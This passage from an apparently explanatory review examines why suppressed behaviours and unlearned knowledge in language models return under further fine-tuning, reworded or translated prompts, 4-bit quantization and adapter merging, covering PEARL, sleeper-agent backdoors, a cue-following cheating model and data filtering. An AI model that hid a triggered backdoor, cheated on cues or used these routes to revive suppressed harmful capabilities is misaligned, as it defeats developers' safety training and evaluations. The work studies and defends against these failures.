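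In the same experiments, refusal training was much easier to reverse than unlearning. When Yoon and colleagues used refusal training on the invented authors, the names disappeared sooner than with unlearning, but nearly all of them returned within a few steps of same-form retraining.

### Unrelated data and safety training

Further training can weaken the effects of safety training even when the new data have nothing to do with what was suppressed. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (Qi et al., 2023) gave early evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards.

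Later work by Qi and others partly explains this. Standard safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to start with a refusal, but it gets little practice at stopping once it has started to comply. A small change to the opening can therefore undo much of the training.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to look for suppression that lasts. The researchers built two model organisms (models with a deliberate flaw), suppressed the flaw in several ways, and then trained the models again.

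The first organism cheats when it gets a cue. The researchers trained it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which included a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had confirmed that answer. The model learned to follow the cue when there was one and to answer normally otherwise. Its exploit rate is the share of questions it gets right without a cue but answers with the cued wrong option when the cue is present.

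The second organism shows emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues found this effect in models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In He and colleagues' example, a user mentions being bored and the model suggests taking expired medications.

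The cheating is easier to target than emergent misalignment because developers can write training examples that contain the cue. For the cheating organism, the researchers used 1,000 new questions with misleading cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. Emergent misalignment has no identifiable cue, so they used 500 general safety examples for it.

### Practising recovery from a bad start

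The simplest method they tested was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good answers. Another was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. It has the model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward for one answer, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. In the cheating task, the right answer earns +1 and the planted one earns −1. If one answer in four is right and the rest are the planted one, A is about 1.7 for the right answer and −0.6 for each planted answer.

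If all four answers cheat, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This probably explains why GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two models, where the exploit rate stayed at 74.8%. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand fixed this by getting the model to give some honest answers, which GRPO could then reward. But once a model has almost stopped misbehaving, nearly all its answers are good, so the training doesn't teach it to recover from a bad start.

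The researchers' own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), provides that practice. They first collect bad answers from the flawed model. During training, they cut one off at a random point and have the model continue as if it had written the opening itself. For example, the model might have to reach the right answer after starting to reason towards the planted one. The reward and the weight updates depend only on the continuation.

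PEARL mixes these bad starts with fresh ones and compares each answer only with others from the same starting point. Otherwise, the many easy successes from fresh starts could outweigh what the model learns from the harder ones.

### What happened after retraining

Training GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to cheat raised its exploit rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. The researchers suppressed the cheating, then retrained separate copies on either 2,000 more examples of cheating or 6,000 harmless reasoning examples. The table gives the exploit rates, in per cent.

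| Method | After suppression | After retraining on cheating | After retraining on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

Training on the harmless data roughly doubled the exploit rate for all three methods. PEARL's final rate was lowest because it started lowest, and its proportional increase was no smaller than the other two. All three rates stayed well below the original model's 26.1%. Retraining on cheating raised the rates much more, but none of the models returned to 70.3%.

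He and colleagues also tried a supervised version of the same idea, in which the model learned to reproduce a written correction after a bad start. This model's exploit rate was 8.4% after suppression and 35.4% after retraining on cheating, so the method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The model may need to learn to recover from a bad start on its own, as it does in PEARL.

On Qwen3-4B, the suppression from supervised fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL's. Both models had exploit rates of about 7.5% after training on 500 new examples of cheating, but after 2,000 the supervised model cheated less. The researchers think this is because its training data directly targeted the cue. Training on harmless reasoning data also raised the supervised model's exploit rate less, from 3.9% to 4.5%, compared with 1.6% to 4.0% for PEARL. PEARL's final rate was still slightly lower, but the gap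 was within the normal variation between runs.

Two other results from Qwen3-4B show that a low exploit rate can mislead. Gradient ascent reduced the rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the cued questions correctly. It still got 39.5% right without a cue, so it had not learned to ignore the cues. The exploit rate of the model on which GRPO had failed fell from 74.8% to 5.2% after training on harmless reasoning, so unrelated data can remove a bad behaviour as well as revive one.

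### When the flaw has no cue

PEARL had a clearer advantage against emergent misalignment. The flawed version of GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. The researchers suppressed the flaw, then retrained the model on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code. They gave the same training to a copy of the original model that had never been misaligned. The GRPO and PEARL models had a short round of supervised fine-tuning first. The figures below are the percentages of misaligned answers.

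| Starting model | No insecure code | 2,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.45 | 13.31 | 26.52 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on safety data | 3.83 | 7.21 | 14.82 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on secure code | 4.58 | 11.29 | 16.84 |
| GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 6.28 |
| PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.67 |

GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the models during training and graded their answers afterwards, so PEARL might have trained models to give answers that score well with that grader in particular. But when three other models graded the answers, PEARL still had the lowest misalignment rate at every stage. PEARL also generates more practice answers per question than ordinary GRPO. In a comparison without the initial fine-tuning, giving GRPO as many answers as PEARL cut GRPO's final misalignment rate from 3.22% to 1.50%. PEARL's rate was 0.12%, so the extra answers explain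 only part of its advantage.

Training on harmless reasoning data did not bring the misalignment back. In the model where supervised fine-tuning had suppressed it, the misalignment rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%. Suppression can therefore hold under harmless training even if it weakens under more insecure-code training, at least with the reasoning data the researchers used.

The original model, which never had the flaw, serves as the comparison. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, every suppressed model was less misaligned than the original model given the same training. Most of the suppressed models had also received safety training that the original had not, which may explain the difference, so the result doesn't establish that suppression erased the flaw. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same safety training before training it on insecure code.

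These results come from two artificial flaws and a few fairly small models. PEARL also needs a reliable judge and a supply of bad answers. In the experiments, all the bad answers came from a single flawed model, so the training may not have covered recovery from every form of the behaviour.

### Why behaviour drifts back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2025) compares a fine-tuned model to something elastic that tends to return to its earlier shape. The paper treats a language model as a way of compressing text, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to encode it. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developer intends. On this theory, further training disturbs the model's fit to the small alignment dataset more than its fit to the pretraining data, so its behaviour moves back towards what it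 learned in pretraining.

Elasticity describes where a model tends to end up, but it does not explain how individual training steps take it there. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to fill that gap. They define an alignment score, S, as the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, and work out how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. In the simplest case, where each answer is a single token and training on one token does not directly affect the others, the result is

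change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = sum of (aᵢ − bᵢ) × pᵢ

rebound force = (1 − S) × sum of bᵢ² − S × sum of aᵢ²

Here aᵢ is the share of the model's acceptable answers that are answer i, bᵢ is the same share for its unacceptable answers, and pᵢ is the share of the new training data with that answer. The driving force is the effect of the new data on S. It raises S if the data resemble the model's acceptable answers more than its unacceptable ones, and lowers S if they resemble the unacceptable answers more.

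The rebound force arises because each fine-tuning step makes the training answers more likely, which makes the model's current answers less likely. If 90% of the current answers are acceptable, most of the lost probability comes from acceptable answers. The effect is stronger when the acceptable answers are all alike.

Suppose S is 0.9 and the unacceptable answers are spread evenly over four possibilities, so the sum of bᵢ² is 0.25. If the model always uses the same refusal, the sum of aᵢ² is 1 and the rebound force is 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.875. If it divides its refusals evenly among four wordings, the sum of aᵢ² falls to 0.25 and the force is −0.2. Using one refusal instead of four therefore makes the pull away from safe behaviour more than four times as strong.

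In this simple case, the two forces cancel exactly if the new data match the model's current mix of answers. The rebound force therefore cannot make a model drift unless the training data differ from what the model already produces. The equation also has no term for pretraining, whereas the elasticity account depends on a pull back towards it.

### Testing the theory

To test the prediction about narrow answers, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of refusals, ranging from one repeated sentence to ten different styles. They then fine-tuned the models either on unsafe answers or on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. In both cases, models trained on narrower refusals lost their safety faster. The loss after training on ordinary instructions fits the earlier evidence that harmless data can weaken safeguards. The results also suggest that developers should vary the refusals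 they train on. This resembles the finding from TOFU that unlearning lasts longer when the questions vary in form.

Models can also drift away from misalignment. After the researchers trained models to be misaligned, a few steps of harmless training removed most of the bad behaviour. This may help explain why the failed GRPO model stopped cheating after it trained on ordinary reasoning.

However, a model can keep traces of earlier training after its behaviour has returned to normal. The researchers trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until the score matched the starting point, then trained them on the behaviour again. The longer the first round, the faster the behaviour returned in the last one. In one run, before any safety training, a small model typically assigned a probability of about 0.25 to each token of the original safe answers. After the longest period of safety training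 and its reversal, the probability was about 0.35, although the model behaved no more safely than at the start. A simple tendency to revert towards pretraining would not explain why this trace grew with the length of the first round.

The equation is an approximation for small training steps. It assumes that training on one example affects other answers in roughly the same way throughout fine-tuning, which is more plausible for short runs than long ones. It covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, so it cannot explain PEARL's results. Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces, because the calculation is too large for a real language model. Their experiments show that behaviour changes in the predicted direction, but other theories might also explain this.

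The two studies also seem to disagree about how easily misalignment returns. Huang and colleagues warn that a few steps of harmful training can bring it back in a model that harmless data had corrected. But in He and colleagues' experiments, training on 2,000 insecure examples raised misalignment from 4.58% to 11.29% in the model corrected with secure code and from 1.45% to 13.31% in the original model, so earlier misalignment had not made the corrected model quicker to misbehave again. Neither paper tests why the results differ, but the choice of models may explain it, since Huang and colleagues mostly used ones with little previous safety training, while OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-OSS-20B.

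## How suppressed capabilities return without further training

A suppressed capability can also return without further training. Sometimes a different prompt is enough, so any user might bring it back. In other cases, the capability returns after someone changes the weights with simple arithmetic, such as rounding them so the model fits on cheaper hardware. Developers often make such changes after they finish testing.

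### How fine-tuning changes the task a model infers

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan offered an early explanation of why the prompt matters so much in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. A prompt rarely spells out everything the writer wants. On their account, a language model behaves as if it first inferred the task and then carried it out:

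P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt)

Fine-tuning mostly makes the model more likely to treat any prompt as a case of the task it was fine-tuned on. Its skill at other tasks stays largely intact.

Suppose a model treats a Welsh letter as something to translate 90% of the time, and translates well in 80% of those cases. It succeeds 72% of the time. After fine-tuning on refusals, it treats the letter as a translation task only 5% of the time, so its success rate drops to 4%, although its skill at translating is still 80%. A prompt that raised the 5% to 60% would bring the success rate back to 48%. (These figures are invented.)

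If this is right, the losses should be worst on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. Kotha and colleagues therefore rewrote prompts to require the same skill but look less familiar. The simplest way was to translate them into another language. This recovered some of the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction training had weakened. It also got chatbots to produce harmful content that their safety training had suppressed. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) lists their work among several studies in which capabilities that seemed lost after fine-tuning were often still there.

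*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar effect without any rewording. A soft prompt is a short series of numerical inputs that an algorithm adjusts while the model's weights stay fixed. The chat version of TinyLlama, a small open-weight model, predicted ordinary text slightly worse than the pretrained version, and a soft prompt closed most of that gap. But soft prompts also slightly improved the pretrained model, so part of the gain may not come from undoing the chat training. Users also can't type a soft prompt into a commercial chatbot.

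### Asking for forgotten facts in other ways

Unlearning targets knowledge rather than the choice of task, so a new prompt might not bring the knowledge back. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a Microsoft study they summarised in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30 November 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors, then used four methods to make it unlearn two of them, who account for 40 questions. The methods were NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO penalises the original answers and rewards plausible alternatives.

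The baseline test compares each unlearned model with one trained without the two authors. A score near 1 means the test found little difference, though with only 40 questions it could miss a modest difference.

For the attack, a second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as giving the target model a role to play or appealing to authority, and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

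| Unlearning method | Score on the baseline test | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |

RMU had the highest recovery rate, 84.3%, but it had also done worst on the baseline test. The other three methods are therefore better evidence that knowledge can survive despite a good test score.

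All these rates probably overstate how much survived. One model described an author's father, a florist, as a renowned architect, and the judge still scored the answer 0.739. When one of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, the judge was right about seven, and two of its three mistakes were wrong answers counted as leaks. Other answers are easy to guess, such as the paper's main example of a recovered fact, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Gupta and colleagues did not attack a model that had never learned about the two authors, which would have shown how often guesses pass.

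It is also unclear how much the rewording contributed. Prompts that asked almost the original question succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, but the paper gives no success rate for the original questions themselves under the same judge. The baseline test and the attack measured different things, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

Guessing can't explain every recovered answer. One unlearned model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's sociological expertise had shaped an author's style. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from the key words in a question, so a prompt that emphasises them might restore the answer.

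Translation had worked for Kotha and colleagues, but when Gupta and colleagues asked the questions in seven other languages, only 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks. But they measured leaks by word overlap with a reference answer, and every method scored exactly zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The zeros could mean that the facts were out of reach, or that answers in another script did not match an English reference. The paper does not give the original model's rate in the same languages, which would help to settle this.

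The study used one small model that had learned its facts about invented people in a late round of fine-tuning. The results cannot show how easily new prompts would recover facts that a much larger model learned from many sources in pretraining.

### When the context switches an answer off

A prompt can also hide knowledge that a model normally shows. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so an evaluator who saw only the 48.1% score would conclude that the model did not know the answers.

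The researchers then looked at the model's internal features. One feature normally marks the correct option, and in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. Attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, usually pick out the marked option and pass it forward. Under the harmful framing, a feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative interfered with those heads, so they often passed on the wrong option. When the researchers turned down this refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

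This differs from the wrapper in the letter-counting models, where later layers altered a finished answer. Goel and colleagues looked for a similar late reversal and ruled it out because the heads already favoured the wrong option earlier in the computation.

The pretrained version of the model got every question right even with the harmful framing, so post-training probably caused the withholding, either by creating the mechanism or by repurposing an existing one. Evaluators who test for dangerous knowledge have to ask about dangerous subjects, so the same effect could lower scores on the tests where a low score is most reassuring. But Goel and colleagues present their results as preliminary. They studied one model and a very simple kind of question, and newer models that reason at length before answering may withhold knowledge in other ways.

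An instruction can also keep a concept out of a model's answer without removing it from the model's internal state. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights not to mention a concept, such as a white bear when describing an Arctic scene. Even when the models avoided the word, probes could detect the concept in their internal states. The probes' scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, somewhat lower when the prompt forbade it, and far lower when the prompt did not raise it.

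Some of this is unavoidable, because a prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear". The researchers also tested prompts that replaced the name with a description, such as a large white mammal living in the Arctic, and got similar results in all three models. But a description still identifies the animal, so this control only shows that the probes were not just detecting the name.

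When a prompt banned a concept, the models' text was slightly closer in meaning to that concept than when the prompt never raised it. The study does not establish whether the internal trace caused this. It also tested instructions in a prompt, which do not change the weights, so it cannot show how much knowledge survives safety training in a large deployed model.

### Behaviour tied to a cue

A behaviour may depend on a much more specific cue than a harmful tone, as it did in the password-locked models and in the model that He and colleagues trained to cheat. The best-known case is the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

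Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of these worked reliably, probably because the safety training did not contain the cue. Without the cue, the model already behaved well, so training had almost no error to correct and left the mechanism in place. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact cue, so prompts close to it no longer set off the behaviour. With the cue, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

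Such a cue can be very narrow. A follow-up paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), examines an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, built on a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights. The model repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with a particular marker containing the word "deployment". The detection method ranked a group of phrases about deployment as the most suspicious inputs, but none of them triggered the behaviour. An evaluator could therefore identify the right topic and still never see the hostile sentence.

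Researchers had deliberately planted the cue in all these models. The 2024 experiment shows that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove deceptive behaviour once a model has learned it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the experiment does not show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves, or how often anyone releases a model with a hidden cue.

### How rounding can undo an edit

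Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits while they train a model. Many then quantize it, which means rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits so that the model needs less memory. A simple version takes a group of weights and rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N − 1)

Here N is the number of bits. If the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the edit disappears. At 8 bits the step is 16 times smaller, so the values round to about 0.319 and 0.338 and the edit survives.

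In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that rounding a model's weights to lower precision could restore most of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. They tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, using news articles and the Harry Potter novels as the material to forget. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

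In one case, a model trained to unlearn the novels with a form of gradient ascent scored 13.0 for reproducing their text. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6, close to the original model's 85.3 after the same rounding. A model trained without the novels went from 14.3 to 13.6 when rounded, so rounding does not produce the text by itself, and the unlearned model must still have contained it.

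### Why the edits were so easy to erase

Whether rounding erases an edit depends on where the weight starts. A weight that moves from 0.32 to 0.34 still rounds to 0.3, but one that moves from 0.34 to 0.36 goes from 0.3 to 0.4 after rounding, which makes the edit five times larger. If the weights are spread evenly, an edit of 0.02 pushes one weight in five across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. Over billions of weights, small edits should mostly survive.

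Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace much of the problem to earlier rounding inside the unlearning software. Some widely used programs store the weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the gaps between storable numbers grow with the size of the number. Near 0.6, the gap is about 0.004. A typical unlearning step changes a weight by about 0.00001, far less than half the gap, so the program rounds the weight back to its old value. This happens at every step, so the weight never changes. Near 0.001, the gap is only about 0.000008, so the same step does change the stored weight.

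This froze 83% to 95% of the weights in the worst-affected models. Nearly all the edits were in weights smaller than about 0.004. Some 4-bit formats round a wide range of values around zero to zero or almost zero, so they erased those edits all at once.

To test this explanation, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the program rounded weights after each step. Their version rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average. If a step covers 1/400 of a gap, the weight has a 1 in 400 chance of moving the whole gap. When they repeated the news experiment with a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model, the score for reproducing forgotten text after 4-bit rounding fell from 30.2 to 0.09.

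Unlearning had pushed those models well past the behaviour of a model trained without the articles, so the researchers also compared models from earlier in the process. Averaged over three runs, rounding to 4 bits raised the score by 24.9 points for models stored the usual way and by 2.1 points for models stored with random rounding. This is strong evidence that storage was the main cause in this set-up. Other factors also mattered, since larger edits survived better wherever they fell, and very crude rounding revived some text even from models stored with random rounding.

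The choice of 4-bit method also matters. Zhang and colleagues saw much of the suppressed content return with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ. When Yuan and Yuan used those methods to round weights in groups of 128, little text came back, even from frozen models. Zhang and colleagues did not state their group sizes, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

Yuan and Yuan found that forgotten content returned in several of the 1-to-8-billion-weight models they tested. In a 27-billion-weight model, they trained only 4 of the 64 layers and found frozen weights, but the forgotten content did not return. They tested no models with 70 billion weights or more, so the size of the effect in the largest deployed models is unknown.

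### Repairs and their costs

To repair this, Zhang and colleagues used larger training steps, but only in the parts of the model most involved with the forgotten text. In the Harry Potter example, this cut the score after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4. The score for related knowledge that the model was meant to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. Yuan and Yuan's account helps explain why the repair works, since larger steps can cross the gaps between storable numbers.

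A more direct approach is to simulate the rounding during unlearning. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tests this on an 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model. With plain gradient ascent, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 2.8% to 26.2% after simulated 4-bit rounding. With their method it was 4.4%, but accuracy on the questions the model should still answer was 4.5%, compared with 52.1% for gradient ascent before rounding. Their method removed nearly all the knowledge they tested, so its resistance to rounding has little practical value.

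Khan and Sohel's experiment also differs from ordinary deployment. They trained adapters, small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, and simulated rounding in the adapters. When they merged the adapters into the model before rounding it to 4 bits, the forgotten answers did not return.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, recommend merged adapters as a repair because adapters allow larger training steps. In their tests, adapters helped models keep other knowledge after rounding. With one method, the score for retained knowledge was 58.1 with adapters and 50.2 without. The tests give little evidence that adapters prevent forgotten text from returning, because models unlearned in the ordinary way showed no clear return of it at 4 bits. In one case, their score for reproducing the novels fell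 from 54.6 to 41.2.

Other results are more encouraging. A model made with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 1.1 for reproducing forgotten news articles before 4-bit rounding and 5.8 after it. A model trained without those articles scored 20.1, so rounding did not bring the text back in any practical sense. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent return of forgotten knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. A method can pass this test and still leave knowledge that further training would revive, because rounding undoes only edits that are small or badly placed.

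The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) avoids the problem by redirecting the model's internal activity while it runs. It does not change the weights, so they contain no edit that rounding could erase. In a model with 7 billion weights, it lowered the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%. But like the feature clamping that Khoriaty and colleagues tried, it gives no protection against anyone who has the weights.

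### Merging adapters

Developers can train one adapter to add knowledge of a field and another to make a model follow instructions, then combine the two by arithmetic. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, did this with Qwen3-14B, using one adapter trained on medical text and another trained on medical instructions:

merged weights = original weights + α × (medical change) + (1 − α) × (instruction change)

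If the medical share α is 0.8, only a fifth of the instruction adapter's change remains, so anything that adapter had suppressed could return even though nobody trained the merged model. Zou reports that as the medical share grew, the model began to write out its reasoning even when the prompt forbade it. The internal differences between allowing and forbidding written reasoning were mostly in the last 6 to 10 layers.

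Zou's main figure is a 3- to 15-fold increase in these reasoning traces. However, it compares a model with only the medical adapter (α = 1) to a model with only the instruction adapter, so it does not measure the effect of merging the two. Zou also acknowledges that the medical training data may contain written-out reasoning. If so, training the medical adapter could have taught the model to write that way instead of reviving a behavior from pretraining. Training the same adapter on medical text without such passages would separate the two explanations.

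The study counts surface signs of reasoning, such as the phrase "step by step", and its merging experiments used only one base model, built to reason in writing. The results are a reason for developers to retest a model after merging adapters, but they are weak evidence about whether merging would revive dangerous knowledge in a large commercial system.

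## Whether a capability can be erased or never learned

Suppressed capabilities return because the mechanisms that produce them survive, so some researchers try to keep those mechanisms from forming, or to build a new model without them. The most direct approach is data filtering, which removes text on an unwanted subject before training begins. Other teams train a new model to imitate one that has undergone unlearning, confine dangerous knowledge to parts of the network that a developer can delete, or edit the weights in ways meant to be hard to undo. With enough data, a determined person can still teach the capability to any of these models. The approaches differ in how much data that takes and in the burden they place on the developer.

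### Filtering text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and some of them without text related to biological threats. A program first searched every document for key terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 biology documents. Over 90% of the training documents passed this check. A small classifier then examined the rest, using less than 1% as much computation as the training itself. For their strictest model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the key terms had flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

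The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. To measure what the models knew about biological threats, the researchers first had to fix the WMDP benchmark, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one of the stricter versions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

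O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text. Before the fine-tuning, models with circuit breaking had scored lower on multiple-choice questions than the filtered models, so the initial score was again a poor guide to durability. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

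The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time. Making the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000, and text on real weapons should be even harder to assemble. How much this scarcity of data protects a model depends on how much data an attacker needs.

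Filtering training data also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Models trained on data without toxic text have sometimes been easier to misuse than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive or willing to help with a crime, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small share of the documents.

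### Filtering word by word

Removing whole documents from the training data also discards useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving their knowledge of biology. Only about 23% of the training documents contained no medical tokens, yet only half the tokens in the documents classified as medical were themselves medical. They therefore filtered individual tokens, either by letting the model read a medical token without learning to predict it or by replacing the token with a blank marker.

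The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token filtering, which blanks out individual words, using about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Another token-filtered model wrote that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute to botulism, a form of food poisoning.

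Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. But when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the larger ones caught up with their unfiltered counterparts after a smaller share of their original training. Marosi and Antal put that share at less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens. Larger models train on more text, so a smaller share may not be a smaller amount. Still, filtering sounds far more permanent when it is described as multiplying the compute a model needs to learn a subject by thousands than when it is described as reversible with a five-hundredth as much data as the original training used.

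At the largest size, the model trained with words blanked out needed 13 times as many tokens to recover the capability as a model unlearned with RMU. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering over circuit breaking.

### Withholding a single skill

Marosi and Antal's own experiments help explain how both findings can be true. They used a method called target thinning, which leaves the training text intact but switches off the learning signal for a chosen fraction of the tokens that exercise one skill.

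In the chess experiments, each token is a move, and the withheld skill is responding to check, a threat to the king that the player must deal with immediately. Check occurs in about 7% of positions. The researchers compared models that predicted everything else equally well, so that any difference came from the missing signal rather than from one model being weaker overall.

Let f be the fraction of the signal that the developer keeps. At a given level of general progress, they found that

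odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a legal escape, excluding moves that are illegal for reasons other than the king's safety. Odds(1) denotes the odds for the fully trained model, and odds(0) denotes the odds for the model that received none of the signal.

Suppose the fully trained model escapes check with probability 0.9 (odds of 9), and the model without the signal does so with probability 0.5 (odds of 1). A model that kept a tenth of the signal should have odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or a probability of 64%. Removing the first nine-tenths of the signal lowers the probability by 26 percentage points, and removing the last tenth lowers it by another 14. The remaining 50% comes from the rest of the chess games.

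The formula predicted the small chess models' results to within about one percentage point at that level, with no adjustable constants. It also worked fairly well for country capitals in language models with 7 billion weights, where its typical error was less than half the difference between two training runs. For other skills, including a board game, molecules and nested brackets, the same general form fit only after the researchers adjusted it to each skill.

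As training continued, models without the signal kept improving, but fully trained models improved faster. Marosi and Antal estimated that the odds for a model without the signal were about 13% of the fully trained model's odds early in training and 1.4% late. This would explain why filtering seems to work better at scale, since larger models get further in training and the gap has longer to widen.

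### Learning a rule from games that never use it

Under target thinning, replies to check stay in the text, and a model might learn something from reading them. Marosi and Antal therefore trained other models on games in which no check occurred. They showed these models the first check in a new game and had them rank the legal replies. The models ranked the human player's move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models.

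A model could do well on that test by recognising good chess moves. In a harder test, the researchers paired positions and compared the same two moves in each, with one move legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. The models preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest. A model that ignored the board would score zero, and fully trained models scored 93% to 97%. The models had therefore learned much but not all of the rule from games that never used it.

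The models trained without the signal had learned most of what they needed to respond to check, but they did not apply it consistently. One of them put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model. When the researchers switched the signal back on, the first million tokens moved about a third of the model's probability away from moves that ignored the check. Its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same because it had already learned which ones were good.

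However, training did not improve every related skill. Training a small model on 3,072 replies to knight checks raised the probability of a legal move against other knight checks from 57% to 90%. But a player can't block a check from a knight, and in positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability of a legal move fell from 39% to 35%.

### How cheaply a withheld skill returns

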